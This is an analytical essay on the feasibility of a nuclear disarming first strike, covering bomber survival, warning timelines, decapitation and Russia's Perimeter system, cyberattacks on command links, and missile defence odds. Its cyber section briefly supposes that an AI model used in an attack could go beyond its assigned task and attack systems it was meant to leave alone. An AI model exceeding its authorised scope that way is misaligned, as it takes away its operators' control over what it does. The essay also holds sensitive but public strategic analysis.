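Attacking bombers on the ground could also provoke the retaliation that a disarming strike must prevent. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows nuclear use in response to attacks on critical military sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear forces' response. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* quotes Keith Kellogg, then the US envoy for Ukraine, as saying after Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers that hitting part of a nuclear triad raises the risk because "you don't know what the other side's going to do". Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but a government that saw missiles approaching while drones hit its bombers might have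 done so.

### What dispersal, shelters and patrols cost

Dispersal gives the attacker more places to hit and shortens the bombers' wait for the runway. If the 12 bombers in the timeline were spread over six bases, two at each, all 12 would escape instead of nine. The attacker would need about 36 warheads, instead of six, to cover the areas around the bases.

Each extra airfield needs a long runway, fuel, mechanics and guards. If the aircraft arrive armed, nuclear weapons would also be in more places where accidents or theft could happen. Spreading bombers out shortens the queue for takeoff, but at an airfield near the coast, the missile's shorter flight may take away more time than the shorter queue saves. The United States plans to increase its nuclear bomber bases from three to five as the new B-21 enters service, mainly because it is buying at least 100 of them. The Air Force asked for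 $6.1 billion for the B-21 in the 2027 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Kristensen and colleagues found that after the drone attack, Russia's Tu-160s were largely scattered, but a large majority of its Tu-95s were together at Ukrainka, with only one or two at each of three other bases. Basing the Tu-95s at Ukrainka keeps them farther from Ukraine, but an attacker with nuclear missiles could now catch most of them at one airfield.

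A roofed concrete shelter would stop many small drones. However, UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites an analyst who concluded from radar images that three of the Tu-22M3s destroyed at Belaya were in hardened shelters. That claim is uncertain, because the loss of an aircraft under an intact roof would be hard to confirm by satellite, and the "shelters" may have been open-topped walls. Shelters are also expensive for bombers as large as the B-52, with its 56-metre wingspan. They help much less against a nuclear missile, because a bomber that survives inside still needs a usable runway.

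Bombers already in the air would survive even an attack that nobody detected. Keeping six of 60 bombers airborne all year would take 52,560 flying hours, an average of 876 per bomber. That would wear out old airframes, tie up crews and tanker aircraft, and bring back the accident risk that ended similar flights in the 1960s. A government might accept those burdens for a few weeks of crisis but probably not for decades.

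### Getting past air defences

A bomber that escapes must still deliver its weapons hours later, against an enemy that knows it is coming. Flying over the target has become too dangerous for most bombers. Kristensen reports in *B-52 Bomber No Longer Delivers Nuclear Gravity Bombs* that US planners have apparently assigned no nuclear bombs to the B-52 since at least 2010, probably because they doubted it could get through modern air defences. Only the B-2, a stealth aircraft that is hard to detect by radar, is still assigned them. Kristensen and colleagues think the slow Tu-95 would also have little chance against such defences.

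Long-range cruise missiles let bombers stay outside enemy air defences. A B-52 can carry up to 20, a Tu-160 up to 12 and a modernised Tu-95 up to 14. Russia's air force claims a range of more than 6,500 kilometres for its new Kh-BD. If that is right, a Tu-160 could fire at Chicago from Russian airspace near Ugolny, a far eastern airfield about 6,100 kilometres from the city. Kristensen and colleagues occasionally see three Tu-160s there. The United States plans to buy 1,087 of its new cruise missile, the LRSO, for the B-52 and the B-21. Kristensen and colleagues put the cost at almost $28 billion, including the warheads.

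The missiles are slow, however. At 850 km/h, the flight to Chicago would take about seven hours, which gives fighters and ground-based defences time to search for them. The side that struck first now faces the problem that Lewis and Postol identified, because it must detect small, low-flying missiles coming from many directions. If six B-52s escaped with full loads and the defences shot down 90 percent of their 120 missiles, twelve would still get through. That would exceed a ten-warhead limit even if no other American weapon had survived.

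## Can the attack arrive before the victim launches?

A victim that launches its missiles on warning, before the attacking warheads land, could spoil even a perfectly accurate strike on its silos, but it has only minutes to do so. Pimpale breaks the process into six steps, and a delay at any one delays the whole process. Sensors gather evidence of a large attack, and communication systems carry it to the leaders, who work out which country is attacking and choose a response. The launch order and its codes then go out, crews launch the missiles, and the missiles fly far enough to escape the explosions.

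### The victim's clock

The timeline below shows how an attack by intercontinental missiles, which take about 30 minutes to arrive, might unfold. The satellite times come from *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the U.S. Department of Defense's latest annual report to Congress on the subject, which says China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Radar detects the warheads later because it cannot see below the horizon. Pimpale puts the warning from the first American early-warning radars at about 15 minutes. Lieber and Press expected Russia's leaders to need at least 15 minutes to absorb the news and respond. The five minutes for sending the order and launching are an assumption.

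| Minutes after missile launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The attacker's missiles leave their silos |
| 1:30 | A satellite detects their exhaust |
| 4:00 | The alert reaches a command centre, and the leaders start to confer |
| 15:00 | Radar confirms the attack |
| 19:00 | The leaders decide to launch |
| 22:00 | The order reaches the crews |
| 24:00 | The victim's missiles are clear of their silos |
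| 30:00 | The warheads explode |

The victim can launch its missiles with six minutes to spare, but only because its leaders start conferring before radar confirms the attack. If they waited for the radar, they would launch five minutes too late. If the satellite missed the attacker's launch, they would have ten minutes to decide.

With these figures, the time left for a decision is the attacking missile's flight time minus nine minutes.

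| Attack | Flight time | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Submarine missile from 3,000 km, on an ordinary trajectory | 16 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Submarine missile from near the coast | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| The same, against a coastal target | 5 minutes | none |
| Weapon released from orbit | a few minutes | none |

### Depressed trajectories and orbital weapons

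A missile normally takes the path that needs the least speed, which carries it high into space. A depressed trajectory is lower and shorter, but the missile has to fly faster or it will fall short. The next table gives the coasting time over a round Earth without air, and the engine burn adds a minute or two.

| Range | Least-speed path | Path that starts at 10 degrees | Extra speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
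| 1,000 km | 7.9 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 48% |
| 2,000 km | 11.7 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 34% |
| 3,000 km | 14.9 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 25% |

In the main essay, Pimpale says that submarine-launched missiles could reach targets 3,000 kilometres inland in 10 minutes. A shorter version, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), gives 2,000 kilometres for the same time. Both distances require a depressed trajectory, and 3,000 kilometres requires a very flat one.

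Long-range submarine missiles are more than fast enough at these distances. Accuracy is the bigger problem, because a warhead on a flat path spends longer in the atmosphere and comes down at a shallow angle. A warhead that is 20 metres too high overshoots by about 25 metres on the normal path to a target 3,000 kilometres away, but by about 113 metres on the 10-degree path. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated the heating, the stress on the missile and the loss of accuracy. They concluded that existing American and former Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases on flat paths at ranges of roughly 2,000 kilometres. A miss of 100 metres hardly matters against a bomber base, which is a soft target. It could matter a great deal against a silo, although the newer American fuze, which corrects errors along the line of flight, may recover some of the lost accuracy.

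Americans worried about such attacks long before anyone had shown they would work. In *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), the CIA considered them an unlikely role for Soviet submarine missiles and expected the missiles to fly standard trajectories.

Weapons already in orbit could arrive with even less warning. Pimpale imagines an attacker breaching the Outer Space Treaty by hiding warheads in a satellite disguised as a data centre. The satellite's passes overhead would look routine on early-warning radar, and the warheads would take only a few minutes to come down. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends most of that time far from any particular silo field. To hit hundreds of silos at the same time, the attacker would need either a very large constellation or a conspicuous cluster of heavy satellites passing over the target country together.

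### The timing dilemma of 1983

An attacker with several kinds of missile also has to decide when to launch each kind. In 1983, the Soviet Union's land-based missiles were its only ones accurate enough to destroy American missile silos, but its submarine missiles could reach American bomber bases much sooner. President Reagan's Commission on Strategic Forces, chaired by Brent Scowcroft, argued that year that this difference in flight times protected both the missiles in silos and the bombers.

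Suppose that the land-based missiles take 30 minutes and launch at 0:00, and that the submarine missiles take 10 minutes.

| Launch of submarine missiles | First explosions, at bomber bases | Time for bombers to escape | Time between first explosions and hits on silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 10:00 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10:00 | 20:00 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20:00 | 30:00 | 30 minutes | none |

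If the attacker launches all its weapons at once, some explode on American bases 20 minutes before any silo comes under attack (the commission estimated "over a quarter of an hour"). The president would no longer have to rely on a satellite or radar to know an attack had begun, so the commission called a launch in that interval a "launch after attack" rather than a launch on warning. If the attacker instead times all its weapons to land together, the bombers have half an hour to escape. In the earlier example of a base with 12 bombers on alert, the last one needed less than 11 minutes to get clear.

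Launching the submarine missiles at an intermediate time does not help the attacker much. The last two columns always add up to 30 minutes, the flight time of the land-based missiles, so taking a minute from the silos gives the bombers one more.

The argument requires bombers to be on alert. None are on alert in peacetime today, so an attacker could have all its warheads land at the same time and still catch nearly all the bombers on the ground, unless a crisis had already put them back on alert.

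### Do accurate submarine missiles remove the dilemma?

The commission expected submarine missiles to become accurate enough in the 1990s to threaten hardened targets. It warned that silos might not stay reasonably survivable beyond the end of the century, even with the bombers' help. American submarine missiles did become that accurate. *The Capabilities of Trident against Russian Silo-Based Missiles* (Lewis and Postol, 1998) was a briefing on the subject to a joint American and Russian meeting. An attacker that can destroy silos from the sea no longer has to wait for its land-based missiles to arrive.

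The number of warheads at sea is one remaining limit. At two warheads per silo, attacking Russia's silos would take about as many warheads as three Ohio-class submarines carry. Attacking China's silos would take nearly eight submarines' worth, which is most of what the United States usually has at sea.

A submarine also can't fire all its missiles at once. At one every 15 seconds, the rate the Congressional Budget Office assumed for Soviet submarines, a boat with 20 missiles would need 4 minutes and 45 seconds. With a 10-minute flight, the last warheads would land almost 15 minutes after the first launch. If the victim's leaders decided within five minutes, its missiles could be clear of their silos 14 minutes after that launch. This would save the missiles in silos targeted by the last three missiles of each salvo, about one silo in seven. For Russia, that would be 18 or 19 silos. More submarines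 firing fewer missiles each would solve the problem, but all of them would have to be in position near the coast.

Accurate submarine missiles therefore shrink a 20-minute gap to a few minutes. This helps the United States more than its rivals, because Russian and Chinese missile submarines mostly stay in defended waters near home. Their missiles would take much longer to reach American silos from there, and boats that moved closer would have to cross open ocean where the US Navy is strongest.

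### How the three countries handle warning

The United States can detect an attack with infrared satellites, a chain of radars and explosion detectors on its GPS satellites. It requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before it retaliates, a rule called dual phenomenology. Under a 1981 presidential directive, the country would not rely on irrevocably launching missiles on warning, though it should be ready to send up bombers, which it can recall. Another aim of the directive was to keep Soviet planners uncertain about the American response. A National Security Council official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm actual explosions before retaliating, and Pimpale thinks this probably still holds. If so, an attack that landed all at once would hit American missiles still in their silos, and retaliation would depend mainly on submarines.

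False alarms explain much of this caution. In an incident that Pimpale dates to 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at night warning that hundreds of missiles were on their way. A second call cancelled the alarm a minute before he planned to ring Carter. In 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflected from a cloud as a missile launch.

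How much a leader should trust a warning depends heavily on how likely an attack already was. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in peacetime is one in a thousand each year, and that satellites produce a convincing false alarm once in ten years. Only about 1 percent of satellite alarms would then be real. If radar wrongly confirmed one in a hundred of the false alarms, an alarm from both sensors would be real about half the time. In a crisis that raised the yearly chance of attack to one in ten, the same double alarm would be real 99 percent of the time. It can therefore be rational for a leader to hesitate in peacetime, and an attacker could exploit that hesitation.

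Soviet planners relied less on launching quickly because their radars, which stood on Soviet territory, would have confirmed an attack too late, and because they expected enough silos and mobile launchers to survive. Russia has since moved towards launch on warning. Its 2024 policy allows nuclear use after reliable information about a massive launch of air and space weapons that cross its border. Its newer radars cover every direction, but Pimpale counts only six of ten planned warning satellites in orbit. He suspects that missiles with less visible exhaust could already go undetected by the satellites, which would leave Russia's leaders with the ten minutes that radar alone allows.

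China is building what the U.S. Department of Defense calls an early warning counterstrike capability. In December 2024, its forces launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike would require. The department thinks the DF-31-class missiles in more than 100 of China's new silos are very likely meant for this. Kristensen and colleagues have identified a probable silo version, the DF-31BJ, from a missile canister shown in a September 2025 parade.

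China may accept a greater risk of false alarms in return for speed. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite a survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI whose authors worried mainly about missing a real attack. Richter and Tom also found Chinese researchers using machine learning to merge data from several sensors into a single assessment. Merging can reduce random errors, but it may leave commanders unable to tell whether two separate sensors agreed. Richter and Tom infer that China probably has no firm rule that two sensors must agree, though they caution that secrecy rules out high confidence.

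If China still stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, most of its silos could not take part in a counterstrike on an ordinary day, however quickly satellites detected the attack.

### Signs before the launch

An attacker's preparations may reveal its plan days or weeks before any satellite detects a missile. Attack submarines might leave port in unusual numbers, bases might cancel leave and move weapons, or someone who knows the plan might talk. The victim can respond to this strategic warning by dispersing its forces, which changes the list of targets and the time available. China's mobile launchers, for example, would leave their garrisons, and more of its submarines would put to sea.

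Pimpale describes how Lieber and Press tried to hide the preparations in their 2006 scenario for an American attack on Russia, which used 2,890 warheads against 799 aim points. Submarines already on patrol would stay out late while their replacements sailed on schedule, so that Russia would notice only a few overdue boats. The United States would also prepare three-quarters of its bombers. Pimpale doubts that Russia's imaging satellites would miss the bomber preparations, and he points out that the air force and navy would have to coordinate for months without a leak.

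The scenario would be even harder to hide today. The United States now has about 1,770 deployed warheads, over 1,100 fewer than the plan used. Better accuracy would reduce the number needed, but Russia might notice extra warheads being loaded. It might also spot the submarines. If each of eight had a 5 percent chance of being spotted near the Russian coast, Russia would have about a one-in-three chance of spotting at least one.

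Warning signs are ambiguous. Submarines go on patrol all the time, and a government that dispersed its forces at every sighting would wear them out. An attacker could also hold repeated exercises until the other side stopped reacting. But a leader planning to destroy an entire arsenal could not assume that the victim would misread every sign. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union ran an intelligence operation, RYAN, to look for subtle indications of an American first strike.

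### The case for a surprise attack in peacetime

Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind. Bombers, mobile launchers and most submarines are then at known bases, so the attacker's only hard tasks are finding the few submarines at sea and hitting everything else before it can launch. Missiles that land in under 10 minutes would arrive before leaders who need 15 minutes could respond. The attacker could gain more time by striking during a solar storm, when leaders might blame natural interference for failing equipment, or by disguising who had fired. Pimpale estimates that killing the leaders would add about 10 more minutes. He considers suppressing launch on warning the most mature part of the attack and the least dependent on AI.

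The 15-minute figure is a guess about how leaders would behave, but the argument does not depend on it much. If every warhead landed within 10 minutes, even leaders who decided in two minutes would be too late. The attacker's timing matters much more. On ordinary trajectories to silos 3,000 kilometres away, the warheads would take about 16 minutes, leaving seven for a decision. The time needed to fire a full salvo would give some silos a few minutes more.

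AI could also help the defender decide faster. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of more than 100 Chinese studies. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could help the United States cut its nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. If the other steps took as long as before, a victim that decided in 90 seconds could launch before any attack that took more than ten and a half minutes to arrive. The 90-second figure is a forecast by worried outsiders, and a decision that fast would leave almost no chance to catch a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note a more hopeful argument that better warning could give leaders more time to think.

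The suggested ruses look less dependable than the fast missiles. An attacker can't schedule a solar storm, and Pimpale concedes that a storm would also hamper the attacker's missile defences. He also concedes that the victim would know whom to suspect if one country were far ahead of the others in technology.

Surprise doesn't help an attacker destroy submarines already on patrol. American submarines could devastate the attacker even if it had destroyed every silo and bomber. Surprise would help most against China, which sometimes has no missile submarine on patrol and seems to keep few missiles armed.

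China could reduce that exposure without new technology by keeping more silo missiles armed and at least one submarine always at sea, though the submarine would have to leave the South China Sea to threaten the continental United States.

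## Would cutting command links prevent retaliation?

The crew of a missile submarine that survives every attack described so far still needs an order to fire. An attacker who could block that order would not have to find the submarine. The same is true of mobile launchers the attacker can no longer track.

Decapitation is an attack on a country's leaders and command system. Eric Edelman, a former US under secretary of defense, calls it the only plausible theory of victory in a nuclear war. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman 2026) argues mainly for spending more to prevent such an attack, and does not claim that one would be easy.

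### How an order reaches the weapons

In the United States, the president decides whether to retaliate. A military aide carries a briefcase with the war plans and secure communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how officers at the Pentagon's command centre then turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it over several channels at once. The crews check it against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to carry it out.

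The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the whole American system has about 250 parts. The table lists the main ones that carry orders.

| Part | Role | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Command centres at the Pentagon and in Nebraska | Prepare and send orders | Fixed and well known |
| Bunkers at Raven Rock and Cheyenne Mountain | Serve as alternates | Weapons that burrow before exploding |
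| E-4B aircraft | Flying command post for the president and defense secretary | Only four, all old |
| E-6B aircraft | Relay orders to submarines; can also launch missiles in silos | Need airfields and tankers |
| AEHF satellites | Carry messages that are hard to jam | Anti-satellite weapons |
| Very-low-frequency (VLF) radio | Reaches submerged submarines | Slow, and shore stations are fixed |

Unlike most radio waves, VLF signals penetrate seawater far enough for a submarine to receive an order without surfacing. An E-6B aircraft can transmit at these frequencies through a long trailing wire, so the submarines do not depend entirely on shore stations.

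Edelman expects an attacker to destroy the fixed sites, which makes the aircraft crucial. Any on the ground would have to take off before the missiles arrived, as the bombers would. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) says that at least one E-4B is always in the air. If so, each of the four would have to fly about 2,190 hours a year, two and a half times the burden calculated earlier for a permanent bomber patrol. That seems doubtful for aircraft from the 1970s. The United States also has mobile ground command posts, which an attacker would have to find too, but little about them is public.

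### One surviving link may be enough

Suppose an order can reach a submarine through five channels and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of cutting each. If the channels fail independently, the attacker cuts all five only 59 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure of cutting all five, it would need about a 99 percent chance of cutting each.

The best argument that cutting command links could prevent retaliation is that real channels can fail together. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere disturbs radio signals and creates an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics across a huge area. Many command sites are also clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs. Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question how well the surviving links would work after an attack. Designers try to reduce these risks by using links that work in different ways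 and shielding them against the pulse, but nobody has tested the whole system in a nuclear war.

American planners in the Cold War expected the Soviet Union to attack communications. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, many war games opened with nuclear strikes on Washington and high-altitude explosions over Nebraska. The planners thought such attacks would make the American response "ragged", and so less devastating. They did not expect the attacks to prevent a response, and even a ragged one could include a submarine with 90 warheads.

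An attempt to cut the links could also provoke the retaliation it was meant to prevent. In 2018 the Trump administration's nuclear posture review threatened to consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked American command and control. Acton agreed that the danger was real but called the threat the wrong solution (*Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, 2018). Even a limited attack might look like the start of a larger one. The AEHF satellites, for example, can carry nuclear orders, but Hays reports that they mostly carry conventional military traffic, so an enemy might jam them for reasons unrelated to nuclear war.

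The timing therefore matters to the attacker. Losing the links an hour before the missiles arrive warns the victim, but if the links fail after the victim's leaders have detected the attack, the order to retaliate may already have gone out.

### What Russia's Perimeter system does

The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its leaders, though many stories about its arrangements are exaggerated. Podvig, the specialist on Russian nuclear forces who criticised Lieber and Press, gives the most careful account in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). He explains that in peacetime Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leaders sent a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a later order. Because this command did not launch anything, the leaders could send it in response to an alarm and then wait for nuclear explosions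 to confirm the attack.

The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if the post confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost. Perimeter was one way to send that order. Its command missiles would transmit the order in flight directly to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Perimeter entered service in 1985. The United States had developed a rocket for a similar purpose in 1961.

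Popular accounts give the machine a larger role. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes a system that checks for a nuclear explosion, tests its link to the General Staff and, if the link is dead, gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz give a similar account, in which the system detects explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. In both accounts, a person still makes the final decision.

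The best-known claim, that Perimeter would launch the missiles by itself, has much less support. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a crisis after notifying the enemy. Podvig finds that the leadership did not support the idea enough to adopt it and that the system never operated this way. He says outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers in the reserve post would have. Russia may have changed the procedure since Soviet times, though he thinks the basics are probably the same.

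Podvig's account also reveals a possible weakness. If an attack killed the leaders before they sent the preliminary command, the reserve post would have no authority to order a launch and the missiles might not respond to one. This strengthens the case for a very fast surprise attack in peacetime. But the attacker would have only a few minutes to stop everyone who could send the command. It would also have to be confident that Russia still uses the Soviet procedure and had not already sent the command. Russia could remove much of the weakness by sending the command early in a crisis.

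If the reserve system worked, it would not need to reach many weapons. One Soviet document suggests that military planners expected only about 15 percent of mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

### Letters, delegated authority and China

Britain has a much simpler arrangement. Each prime minister writes letters of last resort to the captains of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if all communications are lost. The contents are secret, and a letter could tell the captain not to retaliate. But cutting the links would lead the captain to open a letter that might order retaliation, so an attacker would still have to find the submarine.

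Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry such letters. The United States instead passes authority to other people. If the ground command centres stop working, a general or admiral with a staff of about 20 aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified rules. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. The extent of delegation today is secret, so an attacker could not assume that killing the president would leave nobody able to order a launch.

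Delegation is risky because each additional person who can order a launch might do so by mistake or without good reason. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

Little is publicly known about what China's forces would do if they lost contact with the Central Military Commission. In November 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That seems to rule out an automatic launch, but it leaves open whether an officer in a bunker could decide to launch. Edelman reports that China has long invested in deep underground command posts, which suggests it expects its central command to keep functioning during a war.

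China's tight central control could make its command links more valuable targets than those of the other two countries. Most of its warheads are in storage, so in peacetime its missile brigades need an order to receive warheads as well as an order to fire. Cutting the links at that stage might leave the brigades with missiles but no warheads. This risk would be much smaller after China had distributed the warheads, especially if it had also told commanders what to do if they lost contact.

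### Would killing the leaders be enough?

Edelman describes decapitation of the United States as killing the president and the designated successors and damaging the command system badly enough to prevent retaliation. Killing the president alone would cause confusion, but the next official in line could still order retaliation. An attacker would have to reach all the successors or isolate them until their orders would no longer matter.

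Confusion could still help the attacker. In the earlier timeline of an attack by intercontinental missiles, the victim launched with six minutes to spare. Pimpale expects killing the leaders to delay the launch by 10 minutes, which would make it four minutes too late to save the missiles in silos. The delay would not protect the attacker from the victim's submarines, which could wait for a successor to give the order.

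The 2026 strikes on Iran's leadership show that an attacker with good intelligence can find and strike a government's senior figures. AI may have helped the attackers prepare. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military uses of AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the strikes could not show whether killing leaders would stop a nuclear launch order. Nuclear-armed states have spent decades preparing successors, reserve command posts and flying headquarters in case their leaders are killed. Iran's attackers could also wait until their targets were exposed, and strike again if they missed. A disarming strike would have to reach the leaders at the same moment as the silos, launchers, bombers and submarines, and a miss could bring nuclear retaliation before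 a second attempt.

Killing the leaders could even make retaliation more likely. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, if they took it for an accident. An officer in a reserve post would probably know less than the leaders and have less authority to negotiate. Killing the leaders would also leave no one who could order the surviving forces to stop.

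### Cyber operations against command systems

A cyber operation appeals to an attacker because it might disable command links without a missile launch that satellites could detect. Hays notes that the older analogue parts of the American system are less exposed to modern cyberattacks, but that connecting them to new digital equipment creates weak points. The United States is now replacing much of the system, which may make it more exposed.

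A cyber operation supporting a disarming strike is much harder than espionage. A spy who loses access to one computer can try another next month. An attacker planning a first strike must keep its access until the chosen day, despite software updates and new equipment, and discovery would warn the victim. The attacker must then begin disrupting several separate systems within the same few minutes, and can't rehearse on the real systems without risking exposure.

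Suppose an attacker has secret access to five separate systems, and each month it has a 5 percent chance of losing access to each one. After a year, it has a 54 percent chance of still being inside a particular system, but only about a 5 percent chance of still being inside all five. AI could improve those odds by finding new ways in as old ones close. Even with AI, the attacker could not easily tell whether the defender had found an intrusion and left it in place as a trap.

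The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has reported rapid progress in their cyber capabilities. Better models might help with supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it gets from someone else. These attacks matter for nuclear command because they can reach systems with no direct internet connection.

If the attacker relied on AI, the model might also go beyond its assigned task and attack systems it was supposed to leave alone. That could expose a government trying to stay hidden inside an enemy's command system for a year.

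The simulated networks used to test AI models also differ from a real command system, however skilled the models become. Testers know what they have built, can see whether an attack worked, and can run it again if it fails. An attacker would have to build its practice copy from incomplete intelligence about secret equipment, radio links and emergency procedures. Success in every practice run would show only that the model could defeat the copy. If the real crews switched to a radio that the copy lacked, the order to retaliate could still get through.

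Defenders can use AI too. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is already integrating it into cybersecurity for nuclear command systems, although nuclear operations are not its main priority for AI. US law also requires a yearly assessment of how well these systems would withstand cyberattacks. Unlike an attacker, a defender can test the equipment and repair what fails.

### Delay or permanent silence

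Cutting the links for an hour is much easier than cutting them for good, and against some weapons an hour is enough. In the earlier attack on 300 silos with accurate missiles, two warheads per silo left about seven intact. If the victim could not launch for an hour, the attacker could look for the surviving silos and aim two more warheads at each. It would then have about an 86 percent chance of destroying every silo, and would use around 614 warheads instead of the 1,200 needed to send four to each from the start. However, the attacker would have difficulty telling damaged silos from working ones through the dust.

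A delay could also keep bombers on the ground until more missiles arrived. It helps the attacker less against a mobile launcher, because the crew can keep driving while it waits for orders. Unless the attacker can keep watching the launcher, an hour's delay makes it harder to find.

How much a delay helps against submarines depends on what the attacker already knows about their location. If it lost contact with a submarine an hour ago, eight of the nuclear depth charges described earlier could cover the area where the submarine might be. After six hours it would need 275. An extra hour might therefore help a great deal if the attacker had been trailing every submarine and had just lost one, but it would help very little if the attacker had no idea where to look, since even a full day's search would almost certainly fail.

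To avoid having to find the submarines, the attacker would have to keep them from receiving even one valid order for the rest of their patrols, which can last more than two months. The attacker would have to keep finding and destroying transmitters throughout that time, because the surviving authorities could repair one, launch another aircraft or borrow an ally's radio station. If they had only a 5 percent chance of restoring contact each day, they would have a 95 percent chance of doing so within 60 days.

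## Could missile defences stop the surviving missiles?

Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the scheme viable, because even a well-executed first strike will probably miss some weapons. A launcher that the attacker lost track of at a road junction, or a submarine that received its order weeks late, can still fire.

### Three phases of flight

A missile's exhaust is easy to see during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes for today's intercontinental missiles. All the warheads are still on board then, so one hit on a Borei submarine's missile would usually stop four warheads. But the interceptor must arrive within about two to four minutes of launch, so it has to start nearby, and an attacker that has lost track of a submarine doesn't know where to place interceptors.

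In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes on a long flight. This gives interceptors time to travel thousands of kilometres, so one base can protect a large area. Decoys are the main problem because, with no air to slow it, a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The victim can make balloons that look like warheads, hide the warheads inside balloons, or give every object a different shape and temperature.

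In the terminal phase, which starts at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, air resistance slows the light decoys and exposes the warheads. This leaves less than a minute to intercept them, and each battery can protect only a small area. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) counts eight American batteries of THAAD, a system designed to stop shorter-range missiles. The victim could aim at a city that no battery protects.

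### How many warheads would get through?

Suppose that 20 warheads survive, and that the attacker fires four interceptors at each, every one with a 0.55 chance of success. If the shots succeed or fail independently, a warhead gets past all four about 4 percent of the time, and

chance that none gets through = (1 − 0.45⁴)²⁰ ≈ 43%

Pimpale traces President Trump's 2017 claim of 97 percent effectiveness to this practice of firing several interceptors at one warhead. A defence that stops each warhead 96 percent of the time has less than even odds of stopping all of 20 incoming warheads. On average 0.8 warheads would land, so a leader willing to accept ten hits could be almost sure of success.

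Real shots are unlikely to be independent, because the four interceptors rely on the same radars and similar sensors. If the first mistakes a balloon for the warhead, the others may too. The last column of the table assumes a one-in-four chance that the victim's decoys fool the whole defence, in which case all 20 warheads land.

| Interceptors per warhead | Total interceptors | None gets through, independent shots | None gets through, with the shared failure |
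|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 43% | 32% |
| 6 | 120 | 85% | 63% |
| 8 | 160 | 97% | 73% |
| 10 | 200 | 99% | 74% |

Doubling the number of interceptors nearly solves the problem if shots fail independently, but with the shared failure, no number of interceptors can raise the chance of success above 75 percent. The leader willing to accept ten warheads also faces a one-in-four chance of being hit by 20.

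Decoys can also use up interceptors. If each warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, the attacker faces 200 objects. Eighty interceptors, each fired at a different object chosen at random, would on average engage eight warheads and destroy four or five, leaving about 16 to land.

### The American test record

The figure of 0.55 comes from the test record of Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only system the United States has deployed to defend its mainland against intercontinental missiles. GMD has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys the warhead by steering into it. The American Physical Society's 2025 study, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, counts 11 successes in 20 tests since 1999.

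Twenty tests are too few for a precise estimate. The record is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 32 to 77 percent. In the example with 20 warheads and 80 interceptors, the chance of stopping every warhead would be less than 1 percent at the low end of that range and about 95 percent at the high end.

The tests were also easier than a war would be. Only two used targets that imitated the warheads of intercontinental missiles. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to tell them apart by brightness. Testers scheduled every successful test so that sunlight lit the target against a dark background. Crews have fired two interceptors together only once, and have never faced several missiles at the same time.

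The Pentagon's testing office has a more favourable view, and says the system has proved able to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, disputed the conclusions of the study's first edition, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). These positions are partly compatible, since the physicists accept that GMD may work against one missile or a few with simple decoys.

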